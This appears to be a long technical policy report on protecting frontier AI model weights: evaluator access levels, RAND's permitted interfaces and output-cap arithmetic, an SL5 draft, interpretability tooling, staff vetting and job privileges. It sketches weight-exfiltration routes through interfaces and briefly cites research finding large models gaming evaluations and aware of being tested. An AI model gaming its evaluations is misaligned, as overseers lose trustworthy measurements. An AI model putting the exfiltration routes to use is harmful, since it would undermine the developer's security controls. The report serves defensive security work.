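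Outside evaluators already test models without having the checkpoint file. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort their access into three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt) and log-probabilities (which give the model's probability for each possible next token). White-box access adds fine-tuning and gradients (which show how a small change in one number would change the result). Most third-party evaluations are still black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

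The deeper levels of access are useful because log-probabilities make scores less noisy and activations help evaluators find dangerous abilities that prompts alone miss. Log-probabilities can also reveal details of the architecture, such as the width of the model's layers. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through a restricted interface without handing over the weights. The developer's own evaluators could use the same interface, but it would have to be quick because testing periods can be short. Two outside groups, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

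Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. The program calculates a gradient for every weight, so the gradients for a single step take up as much space as the model when stored at the same precision, but nobody needs to take them off the training machines. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The machines that generate answers must receive the updated weights repeatedly, so one job may copy the model far more often than any researcher would, but those copies pass between programs inside the cluster.

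Most failed runs leave logs that show which machine or program broke. If the error suddenly jumps, an engineer may also want to know which layer went wrong. A program can open the checkpoint and report each layer's smallest, largest and average values, and how many values are invalid. It should not report these statistics for very small groups of weights, because they could reveal individual weights.

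Converting or moving a checkpoint requires even less human involvement. An automated job can convert the file, encrypt the result with the same key and run the standard tests. A copying program can move the encrypted file without a key, and only the jobs at the destination need one.

### Why interpretability is harder

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) explains that the main methods need activations from running the model, access to its internal states, or both. *TDHook* (2025) describes another group of methods that work on the weights, either by tracing connections between the model's components or by editing the weights. An interface that returns only activations can't support this second group.

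Activations are also bulky. If a model produces 16,384 numbers per token at each layer and stores each in two bytes, one layer's activations take up about 33 kilobytes per token. Dictionary learning, a popular method, searches a large collection of activations for recurring patterns. Activations from a billion tokens at one layer would fill 33 terabytes, more than 40 times the size of the largest *K2-Horizon* model.

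Researchers therefore have to train the dictionary next to the model. The finished dictionary may have to stay there too, because a million patterns of 16,384 numbers each would take up another 33 gigabytes. The researcher can reasonably take away a list of the most interesting patterns and some examples of each.

### RAND's three permitted interfaces

From SL3 upwards, RAND wants every authorised user to access the weights through an interface that makes them hard to copy. It calls these "permitted interfaces" and suggests three kinds.

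The most restrictive option offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns tokens. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RAND proposes two functions for trusted researchers. One runs the model forwards, taking a numerical version of the input and returning the results of the final layer. The other runs it backwards, taking gradients for the final layer and returning gradients for the input. Neither returns weights or results from the middle layers, so most interpretability work would need further functions.

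Reviewing such functions takes skill, because a function can leak the weights without copying the file. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position, which someone could run repeatedly to collect every weight. It also warns against letting researchers supply their own loss function, the formula that measures the model's error, because an engineer could easily use it to extract the weights.

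The second kind lets researchers upload code and data freely and run any code they like on a secure server. Everything that leaves the server goes through a second connection that caps how much data can get out, so a thief would have to take the model out in tiny pieces.

The third is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code and see unlimited output, but only on computers with no outside connections, in a room where guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving. People can leave with only what they remember or write down. RAND considers this a promising approach for work that needs the most flexibility, though it costs more and is harder to scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar idea for auditors, the clean room, which is an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information.

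RAND says that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, fit none of the three because they give full access to the weights. This software usually loads the model into the researcher's own session, where one more line of code can save it to disk. A capped server and an isolated room both allow any code, so the same programs could presumably run in either, and the company would mainly have to change where researchers run them.

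### RAND's example limits don't add up

For the capped server, RAND suggests a total output of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. It also mentions a connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, a figure of about 100 bits per second, and a personal quota of 1 gigabyte a month. Converted to the same units, for a model of 1 terabyte, they look like this:

| Example | Bits per second | Per year | Share of the model per year |
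|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 100 | 0.4 GB | 0.04% |
| 400 KB an hour | 890 | 3.5 GB | 0.35% |
| 1% of the model a year | 2,500 | 10 GB | 1% |
| One quota of 1 GB a month | 3,000 | 12 GB | 1.2% |
| Fifty such quotas | 152,000 | 600 GB | 60% |

The first two rows may not conflict. RAND's wording suggests that 100 bits per second is one person's reading speed, and at that speed a connection of 400 kilobytes an hour could serve about nine people reading continuously.

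The quota is harder to reconcile with the rest. A connection of 400 kilobytes an hour carries only 288 megabytes in a 30-day month, so even a researcher who had it to themselves couldn't reach the one-gigabyte monthly quota. A researcher who did use the full quota every month would take out 1.2% of the model in a year, which exceeds the limit for all researchers combined.

RAND suggests giving quotas to no more than, for example, 50 accounts. To stay within 1% a year, their holders would have to share 10 gigabytes, or about 17 megabytes each a month. That is enough for reading text, since someone who reads at 100 bits per second for 160 working hours gets through only about 7 megabytes. It is very little for interpretability, since in the example above 17 megabytes would hold one layer's activations for about 500 tokens, roughly a page of writing.

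### How long 50 quotas would take to move a model

Because a four-bit copy still performs decently, RAND advises basing the limits on that size. For a terabyte model with two bytes per weight, it is 250 gigabytes. If every account used its full quota for theft,

time = size / (accounts × quota) = 250 GB / (50 × 1 GB a month) = 5 months

| Accounts using their full quota | Time to move 250 GB |
|---|---|
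| 1 | 21 years |
| 10 | 2 years and 1 month |
| 20 | 1 year and 2 weeks |
| 50 | 5 months |
| 100 | 2½ months |

The last row matters because RAND elsewhere allows up to 100 people this kind of access. RAND tolerates some leakage because a slow theft is less feasible and less useful. Five months may not be slow enough, since a model that old could still be close to the best available.

A thief might also need less than 250 gigabytes. A quarter of the four-bit version might already be dangerous, and fifty quotas would be enough to move that much in about five and a half weeks. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory. Under that assumption, the 1% limit for a terabyte model would be 1 gigabyte a year for the entire company, which one researcher could use up in a month.

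An intruder who controls the identity provider could log in as all fifty researchers and use their combined quotas, even though the researchers themselves are unlikely to conspire. Capping the server's total output and dividing it among the researchers is safer. Hiring more people then reduces each person's share without shortening the time a theft would take. If the company insists on full personal quotas and wants at least a year to notice a theft, it can give those quotas to at most 20 people.

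At SL4, RAND calls for enforcing the cap in hardware, for instance with bandwidth-limited cables, on every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside. Its example cap is 5% of the model's size per year. For the terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a four-bit copy would take five years to get out.

At SL5, RAND would let up to 50 gigabytes a month leave a completely isolated network, which brings the time back down to five months. But exports should be rare, several people have to review each one, and the SL4 cap still applies to any continuous connection. The monthly figure is better understood as an upper limit on material that people have already inspected.

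The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output caps. Some considered them extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate research, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Based on the arithmetic, the effect on research seems to depend heavily on the task. A cap that an evaluator would never notice could, within minutes, stop the work of someone who studies activations.

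### What the SL5 draft would change

RAND's SL3 scheme relies on an isolated network and lets engineers run whatever they want inside it. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also restricts what code can run. It allows only programs on an approved list to run in a weight enclave, and it requires developers to test and sign all code before it goes in. It also bans interactive coding there, for production engineers as well as researchers, so a researcher can't type a command, look at the result and try another.

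Interpretability work that needs direct access to the weights moves inside the enclave, along with training, fine-tuning and inference. The draft applies these rules to "covered models", meaning those that pass a capability threshold the developer sets. Researchers can study models below the threshold elsewhere on the isolated network, where the rules allow quick experiments with code that hasn't had full human review. Experiments that AI models write and run also belong there, in confined environments.

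Hardware physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. The draft gives no number and lists the right threshold as an open question. The approach also depends on the model being much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave, and the draft says a developer would need other controls if that stopped being true.

If the limit were set at RAND's 5% figure, a terabyte model could output about 1,600 bytes a second, or 400 tokens a second at four bytes of text per token. That might be enough for half a dozen AI agents writing code, but not for a company that uses hundreds of them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, combining results inside it, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside with the model.

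Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave must fit within one facility and can't have a direct network connection to another. Moving a terabyte checkpoint through a connection capped at 5% of its size a year would take 20 years, so staff would carry it instead. Carrying checkpoints is tolerable for an occasional move, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites may become infeasible. They speculate about reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

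RAND describes another, even stricter SL5 design. The weights would be stored in a sealed device that can only fine-tune and run the model, with hardware limits on the loss function. Interpretability researchers would get very little from such a device, and RAND expects at least some of their work to happen on an isolated network instead.

### Tools that return activations without the file

Academic researchers have been building remote access for a different reason, which is that most of them can't afford the hardware to run large models. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2025), Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the best-known system. It works like this:

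1. A researcher writes an experiment in Python on their own computer, stating which internal values to record or change.
2. The NNsight software turns the experiment into a list of operations, called an intervention graph.
3. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, runs those operations on a model that it has already loaded and shares among many users.
4. The service sends back the values that the researcher asked to save.

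NDIF says this lets people study a large model "without taking custody of the weights". An AI developer would want this arrangement, but NDIF hosts models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so its designers had little reason to stop users from taking the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* lists access to a model's parameters among the software's features. A developer would have to remove that feature before using the system for a secret model.

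An interface that replaces raw copies would also have to limit how much data it returns, even when reviewers have approved every operation. Activations from both sides of a layer can reveal a good deal about the weights in between, so an interface that never outputs weights can still leak information about them.

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports a European trial in which 16 researchers had access to a similar remote service for about six weeks. They mostly used it to swap activations between runs and to see what a model would have predicted at each layer. Activation downloads sometimes took as long as 30 minutes, connections occasionally failed, and the service had no built-in support for dictionary learning.

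About half of the survey respondents estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more. These results are encouraging, but few participants gave feedback, and the shares would fit a total of just six people. The results also don't transfer well to AI companies, because respondents were comparing the service with having too little hardware. A researcher at an AI company who can already open the checkpoint file would probably lose time by using the service.

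Participants asked for a way to combine several steps in one request, such as picking out the strongest activations and then testing them. This would be more convenient and also more secure, because the service would return only the final result, not the intermediate data.

The UK AI Security Institute's *vLLM-Lens*, built for larger models, adds activation access to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It works on open models with up to a trillion weights. In one test on a smaller model, vLLM ran about 20% slower while recording activations but was still eight times faster than the standard research library. *vLLM-Lens*'s developers tuned it on the same computers they used for the comparison, so the test may overstate its speed advantage.

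vLLM-Lens trades flexibility for speed. It reads and changes only the residual stream, the running result that each layer passes to the next. A researcher who wants to see how the model's attention mechanism weighs earlier words has to add new code or use another tool. *nnterp* (2025), which gives NNsight a common interface for 21 families of models, can't provide those attention values either when a model uses Flash Attention, a popular, fast way to compute attention. Its developers were still exploring how to run it remotely through NDIF.

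On a secure server, adding code to such a tool means another review. But many studies need to return only a little output if the analysis runs next to the model. The vLLM-Lens developers tested three lie detectors, small programs that look for signs of deception in activations, on 371 conversations. The test took under four and a half minutes with a trillion-weight model. Returning one score per detector for each conversation would take a few kilobytes, compared with 6 gigabytes for a layer's activations, at 33 kilobytes a token and an assumed 500 tokens per conversation.

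### What the restrictions would cost research

The ban on interactive coding probably slows research more than any other rule. A researcher who tries 20 variations of an experiment in an eight-hour day, each depending on the last, would manage about six if every variation had to wait an hour for testing and a signature. The delay affects exploratory interpretability research most, because one surprising result often determines what to look at next.

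Delays here can also make a model less safe. Developers use evaluation and interpretability to find dangerous behaviour, and Charnock and colleagues argue that shallow access leads evaluators to miss it. A rule that protects the weights but causes researchers to examine the model half as closely before release replaces one risk with another.

Researchers can do much of the early work on a different model, though small ones aren't always good enough. *vLLM-Lens* cites research that found one large model gaming its evaluations and another showing awareness that it was being evaluated, but didn't find these behaviors in smaller models. Both large models have open weights, so a researcher can develop a method on a model like that, with no cap and no signatures, and take only the finished program into the enclave. This doesn't help with faults that exist only in the secret model.

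A developer could also sign the tool once instead of signing each experiment. Reviewers would approve a fixed set of operations, and researchers would combine them in something like NNsight's intervention graph. This would restore most of the speed, but researchers could again combine individually harmless operations to send weights out. It is also unclear whether the draft would count such a tool as an interactive coding environment. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of checking workloads like interpretability as an open question. A signed tool seems a reasonable risk if a strict hardware cap backs it up, because a reviewer's mistake would then leak megabytes rather than the whole model.

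Below SL5 the burden is much lower. A company can first automate conversion and transfers, since neither requires anyone to see the weights, and then move evaluation and routine fine-tuning to reviewed functions. Exploratory work can go to a capped server. The few people who need to look at the weights themselves, or at more activations than the cap allows, would have to travel to an isolated room.

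## Should researchers who handle checkpoints be treated as administrators?

Restricted interfaces reduce the number of people who can read a model's weights, but some researchers will still need to. A company has to decide whether these researchers should follow the rules it sets for administrators, such as background vetting, a dedicated laptop, a separate account, recorded sessions and a second person's approval. The researchers can read the weights but have no administrative power, so the standard tiers don't determine which rules should apply to them.

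### Three ways to classify the same researcher

One view is that these researchers should count as administrators, because the highest tier exists to prevent the harm of someone reading the weights. A company guards its identity provider so strictly largely because an intruder could use it to get a readable checkpoint, and a researcher who can load that checkpoint already has that access. Her account may also be easier to steal, because she installs new packages and runs colleagues' code all day, while a careful administrator uses a privileged account for little besides administration.

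One argument against treating researchers who handle checkpoints as administrators is that they can do less. A researcher can't give anyone else access, open models outside her project, or switch off the log of what she reads, while an administrator may be able to do all of this. Strict controls would also disrupt a researcher's work more, because she might load a model 15 times a day, while an administrator might need the strongest privileges a few times a week. Finally, a small group is easier to guard. If a company with 30 administrators put 400 researchers under the same rules, it would probably end up relaxing the rules for all 430.

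One compromise is a separate class for people who can read model weights. They would have no administrative rights and would face strict limits on how much data they could export, but they could do everyday work without asking for approval. But the safety of this option depends on the export limit. If a researcher can copy a whole checkpoint to her laptop, she has the most dangerous power of the highest tier with fewer precautions.

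A company that applies administrators' rules to researchers should still keep those researchers out of the administrators' groups, which come with powers they don't need.

### What people have taken so far

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had let approved outside researchers download its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for leaking a quantised copy of one of its models. Neither leak appears to have required administrative power over the developer's systems, because the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

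In the best-documented prosecution, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors said he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, while his job gave him access to it. He copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The trade secrets covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and cluster software, and prosecutors did not list model weights among them.

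The AI company xAI made similar allegations in 2025. In August it sued a former engineer who had worked on its Grok models, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that another departing engineer had sent source code to his own device. Both suits were mainly about code, documents and know-how.

These cases show that people with ordinary access can do serious damage, which supports treating researchers strictly, but they don't show that a limit designed for weights would have helped. Two thousand pages of plain text take up roughly 6 megabytes, less than 1% of the one-gigabyte monthly quota RAND suggests for each researcher, so Ding could have stayed within it.

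There are also very few such cases, and they include only thefts that someone noticed. Far fewer people can open a frontier model's weights than can open internal documents, so it is hard to know whether insiders have been less interested in weights or have just had fewer chances to take them.

### How many people should be able to read the weights?

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security in government and six in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

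The experts disagreed particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND's own limits for SL3 depend on the kind of access:

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
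|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with capped output | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

The total could be 100 to 170 people, depending on how much the groups overlap. The limits partly satisfy both sides, because only 20 people can copy the whole model, a number arguably in the low tens, while many more can do research with it. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity. The experts might have disagreed less if they had discussed each kind of access separately.

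A simple model shows how much the number matters. Suppose each person has the same chance p of stealing the weights, or agreeing to help a thief, in a given year. If n people can each act alone, and their decisions are independent, then

chance of at least one dishonest person = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the theft needs two dishonest people, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With p at one in 1,000, the results are:

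| People with access | Each can act alone | Any two must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |

The one-in-1,000 figure is made up, so the comparison between cells matters more than the percentages. A hundred people who need a partner to steal are about four times safer than 20 who can act alone. A company that can't reduce its research staff to the low tens can still reduce the risk a great deal by making theft require two people.

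In practice, approval is weaker than this, because an honest colleague may approve a request that hides a theft, and an intruder may control both accounts. A foreign intelligence service would also choose its targets carefully, so the chances wouldn't be independent. Cutting the number of people with access helps against all of these, but if each remaining person can still act alone, it helps less than the experts who wanted a number in the low tens might hope.

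At SL3, RAND also recommends that nobody have persistent access, so permissions have to be renewed periodically. Security staff have to review sensitive actions before they take effect, and RAND accepts that this may cause significant delays. They also check a sample of the inputs and outputs of the systems that hold the weights. RAND's approach is closest to the separate class, since it relies on restricted interfaces and gives researchers no administrative role.

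### Personnel levels in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft puts researchers and administrators on the same scale, which assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) based on its access to protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians, who handle the weights in separate compartments. The draft describes much of what each level involves but leaves the full definitions to a separate framework document.

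| Level | What the access agreement covers | Additional vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also two-person approval and notice of travel | Interviews with the employee and references |
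| SenL-5 | Also rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Interviews and intensive monitoring of work in compartments |

Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the check every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Because these intervals differ little, the higher levels depend more on interviews and monitoring than on frequent rechecks.

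Under the draft, at least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian, so two researchers can't approve each other's requests. If five of the 100 people in the model above are custodians and every pair must include one, the chance that insiders could steal the weights falls from 0.46% to about 0.05%. However, the five custodians become the obvious people to bribe or threaten, and research may stop when none of them is available.

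A researcher who only submits signed programs to a weight enclave presumably doesn't need to be a custodian, since the program handles the weights and she sees only the output. But someone who configures the enclave and someone who carries a checkpoint between buildings may both need the highest level, even though only the first is an administrator in the usual sense.

Companies are limited in how well they can vet people for the most sensitive roles on their own. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* describes two ways to vet people who can enter weight enclaves without an escort. A company can partner with a government, which would use its own powers to investigate these people. This gives the strongest assurance but might require new laws. Otherwise, the company can apply the sensitivity levels on its own, though government information would help a great deal. *AI Security Priorities*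 (2026) similarly proposes clearance-like systems for AI companies outside classified programmes, run by security officers who know how to judge difficult cases.

Employment law also limits how US companies can vet employees. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, lets employees request a copy of certain background reports by outside investigators. This can prevent a company from commissioning a check for foreign influence, because the report might reveal to a suspected spy what investigators know. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

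Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only basic checks. People who query unreleased models, or run biological or cyber evaluations, would face closer scrutiny of their foreign contacts. The strictest vetting would be for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This seems right for both administrators and researchers, because a large debt or a threatened relative is equally worrying in either role.

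### Which controls stop whom

The other controls work differently depending on who has access. The table compares a dishonest administrator and a dishonest researcher with an outsider who has stolen the researcher's account.

| Control | Dishonest administrator | Dishonest researcher | Intruder with the researcher's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | May reveal a risk before the person gets access | Same | No effect |
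| Dedicated workstation | Little effect beyond blocking easy ways to copy files | Same | Stops intruders who can't also control the workstation |
| Timed access | Prevents misuse between approved tasks | Little effect during a project | Makes an old stolen login useless |
| Two-person approval | Stops changes to permissions or keys by one person | Stops one person from copying a checkpoint or raising a quota | Same, unless the intruder also controls the approver's account |
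| Session recording | Useful if the administrator can't alter the recording | Deters theft and helps investigators | May reveal unusual behaviour |
| Output quota | Little effect if the administrator can change or bypass it | Slows bulk theft to months or years | Same |
| Separate account | Little effect | Little effect | Stops an intruder who has only the everyday account |

The output quota is the most useful control on researchers because it works without anyone having to tell honest researchers from dishonest ones or intruders. It is much less useful as a control on administrators, because someone with root on a node can usually read the weights without going through the interface that counts the output, unless hardware enforces the limit on the whole system.

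A separate account and a dedicated workstation are worth copying from the administrators' rules. They do little against a dishonest researcher, but they stop an intruder who takes over her office laptop through a malicious attachment from using it to reach the weights. They work only if the research account refuses logins from every other machine and she doesn't read email on the workstation. The main drawbacks are needing a second laptop and some inconvenience, which doesn't increase each time she starts a job.

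Time-limited access is less useful for reading checkpoints than for administration. An administrator may need an hour to repair a server, and ending access after that hour prevents a lot of misuse. A researcher may need a model for three months, and a job can read all of it in seconds. Ending access when a project ends is still worthwhile, because it removes unused permissions that people would otherwise forget about.

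Researchers' session recordings also need a different kind of review. An administrator's session may be a few dozen commands that a colleague can read in a minute, while a researcher's program may have thousands of lines. Reviewers could check a sample and look closely at anything that produced unusually large output. Just Security recommends logging internal model users' prompts and the models' outputs instead of which files the users open, because a model can generate sensitive information that was never in a file.

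On balance, the separate class is the best choice for a researcher who works behind a well-enforced output limit. She should have the same vetting as an administrator with similar access, and the separate account and workstation, but she doesn't need approval for each job. If the company has no such limit, it should apply the administrators' rules in full until it does. Those rules should also apply in full to anyone who can copy whole checkpoints, because an output limit can't protect weights from someone whose job is to move them.

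### What strict treatment would cost

The main drawback of treating researchers as administrators would be the time spent on approvals. Suppose 60 researchers each load a sensitive model 15 times a day. If every load needs a colleague's approval and each request takes two minutes to check, staff would spend 30 hours a day checking 900 requests. That is nearly four people's full-time work, not including the time researchers spend waiting.

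If each researcher instead needs approval once every two weeks, there are about six requests a day, which take 12 minutes in total to check. Reviewers could then spend ten times as long on each request and ask which model the researcher needs and why a less sensitive one wouldn't do. This gives up some protection, since a dishonest researcher can misuse the access during those two weeks, but the output limit helps with that.

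This arithmetic leaves out less visible losses, such as experiments that nobody tries because the paperwork is too much trouble. The evidence on these losses is mostly expert opinion. RAND found that the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those experts expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and that estimates of the costs and benefits varied widely.

A rule that excludes people by category can also block people outside that category. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

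Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. A company that barred foreigners from reading model weights could lose many of its best researchers, some of whom might join competitors in other countries. Just Security therefore recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct, although some export rules would still require a licence for particular nationalities.

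### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities are harder to classify because another organisation employs them. The developer may be unable to vet them or choose their laptops, and it can't always turn them away. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", but doesn't define how much is sufficient. This includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures where appropriate.

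*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is meant to give developers and evaluators a shared way to describe the risks of such access. It draws on consultations with 39 experts, carried out for RUSI, a British security institute, with support from Google. The seven risks it lists include stolen credentials, accidental exposure, persistent access and theft of the model.

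Black-box, grey-box and white-box access are numbered AL1, AL2 and AL3. An AL1 evaluator can't read the weights but may still need careful vetting when testing an unreleased model without its safeguards, because the model's answers could be dangerous.

AL2 adds access to some of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it. This fits the separate class well because the developer can run the fine-tuning on its own machines and limit how much data it returns.

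AL3 includes the full weights and training data, and can include permission to change the weights. An evaluator with that permission has more power over the model than a researcher at the developer with read-only access, and could sabotage it as well as steal it. Hurel and colleagues think AL3 probably produces the most accurate assessments, so refusing it would probably make safety assessments less accurate. But giving evaluators the weights file would break RAND's SL3 rule that even authorised users can't read the weights directly.

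A developer can avoid most of this conflict by having evaluators work on its premises or through its own restricted interface. It can lend them a workstation, give them an account that expires when the evaluation ends, and let them change a temporary copy of the model that nobody will deploy. Evaluators lose some independence this way, because the developer can see what they are testing. An agreement could limit who at the developer may look at the evaluators' work and when.

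Hurel and colleagues divide responsibility for security measures between the developer and the evaluator. This is sensible because the developer can close an account but can't delete a sensitive result from another organisation's computers. A small evaluator may not be able to afford its own SL3 security, which is another reason to keep the data with the developer.

### What a researcher knows

A researcher also knows how the company trains its models. File permissions cannot control that knowledge, because an employee can explain a new training method in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques and design know-how "algorithmic insights."

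The methods can be very valuable. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole two years of these improvements could in principle train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power.

The experts consulted were most concerned about human sources, including employees who reveal too much at a conference or in casual conversation. One knowledgeable employee can be enough for a thief to succeed. Some of the other routes considered, such as exploiting former employees, are feasible even for amateurs.

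Most of the rules for administrators do not prevent researchers from disclosing what they learn. A researcher still remembers what she learned after her timed access expires. An output quota large enough for her to read her results is also large enough for a description of the method that produced them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments instead, so that each researcher learns only the methods needed for their own work. Each compartment has a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. To resist state attackers, they would add travel rules and require employees to report certain relationships. They would also require people to take holidays and rotate duties, since whoever takes over a job may notice irregularities.

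They expect these rules to interfere with work more than protecting weights does, because the rules affect conversations and documents throughout the company. A researcher who doesn't know what the next team has discovered may spend a month repeating its work. A company might reasonably protect its methods less than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of aiming for level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

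The company therefore needs to record what people know separately from what they can read. An engineer with root on every training node may understand little about how the model learns, and a research director may know nearly every important method without ever opening a checkpoint. However, weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a company that keeps a new method in one compartment also has to consider who outside that compartment can read the weights of models trained with the method.

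## What privileges do training jobs, service accounts and AI agents hold?

People rarely open a checkpoint themselves. Inference machines load the model automatically, and when a researcher runs a job, the job reads the file and she looks at the output. So besides vetting researchers and giving them separate laptops, a company has to decide what each program may read and who can trigger those reads.

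### How a job gets its identity

Slurm usually runs a job as the person who submitted it, which is the simplest method. The log then shows the right person, but the job can read everything that person can, including models it doesn't need. On Linux, a running job also keeps the group memberships it started with, so a researcher's job may still be able to read a project's models after the researcher leaves the project.

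Kubernetes normally puts the token for a job's service account in a file inside the container, where any program in the container can read it. The NIST post *Back to the Future* warns that tokens like this work for anyone who gets hold of them. If the token is tied to a private key, a thief needs both, but someone with root on the node can usually take both.

Workload identity avoids stored credentials by checking what a job is before giving it an identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list a framework for this called SPIFFE and its software, SPIRE. In outline it works like this:

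1. The job asks a small program on its node for an identity.
2. That program checks facts about the job, such as its service account and container image.
3. If the facts match a registered entry, the identity service issues a short-lived certificate or token.
4. The job presents it to the storage system or key service, which decides what that identity may read.

Anyone who can edit the registered entries can give their own program a training job's identity, so they belong in the highest tier. The entries also need to check more than the service account, because otherwise anyone who can create workloads with that account gets the identity. Checking the image's fingerprint as well limits the identity to approved programs, provided those programs don't load unreviewed code from a shared folder.

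### What a shared service account hides

Many teams run all their jobs under one service account because it is easy to set up. A company might have ten sensitive models and 60 researchers in five teams of 12, where each team needs two of the models.

| Account that runs the jobs | Models each researcher's jobs can read | Researchers who could be behind one log entry |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 10 | 60 |
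| One for each team | 2 | 12 |
| One for each researcher and project | 2 | 1 |

The shared account needs permission to read all ten models, so every researcher who uses it can read all ten. Stricter access rules on the models can't fix this, because the storage system receives the same account name no matter who submitted the job. When someone leaves, the company can't close the account without stopping everyone else's work.

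The submission tool can record who asked for each job, which helps an investigator later but doesn't stop the job from reading the other eight models. The last row of the table requires many more accounts, but software can create them when a project starts and delete them when it ends.

### A ranking rule for programs

In the control graph, a program ranks as high as the most privileged resource it can reach, and anyone who can start or change the program ranks at least as high as it does. Programs, like people, need separate ranks for access to weights and for administrative power.

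"Start" here means running the program with code, inputs or settings that one chooses. Someone who can only trigger a preset run and receive a score gains just that score.

**An evaluation job** that loads a checkpoint can read the model's weights, even if it reports only a percentage. So can everyone who can change the job's code. That group can be large if each test comes with its own marking program, because every test author can then run code beside the weights. The company can avoid this by having the job send its questions to a separate program that serves the model. The job then needs permission to query the model but not to read the checkpoint file, and the test authors' code no longer runs beside the weights.

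**A checkpoint converter** reads a whole model and writes a new copy. If it can also overwrite old files, whoever controls it can sabotage a model as well as steal it. Its identity should be able to read one source and add files to one destination, without permission to delete or replace anything. Some checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so anyone who can supply an input file in those formats belongs in the same privilege tier as the converter. An engineer who can only choose a model and an output format from a list belongs in a lower tier.

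**A notebook server** lets researchers run code in a browser a few lines at a time. Users can run any code they like, so each user belongs in the same tier as the account that runs their session. If all sessions share one account, an intern studying a public model may be able to read the newest secret one. Giving each user a separate account prevents this, but the server must then be able to start a session as any user. That gives it administrative power over their accounts, so the server and its administrators belong in the highest tier if even one user can load sensitive weights.

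### How much of the work agents do

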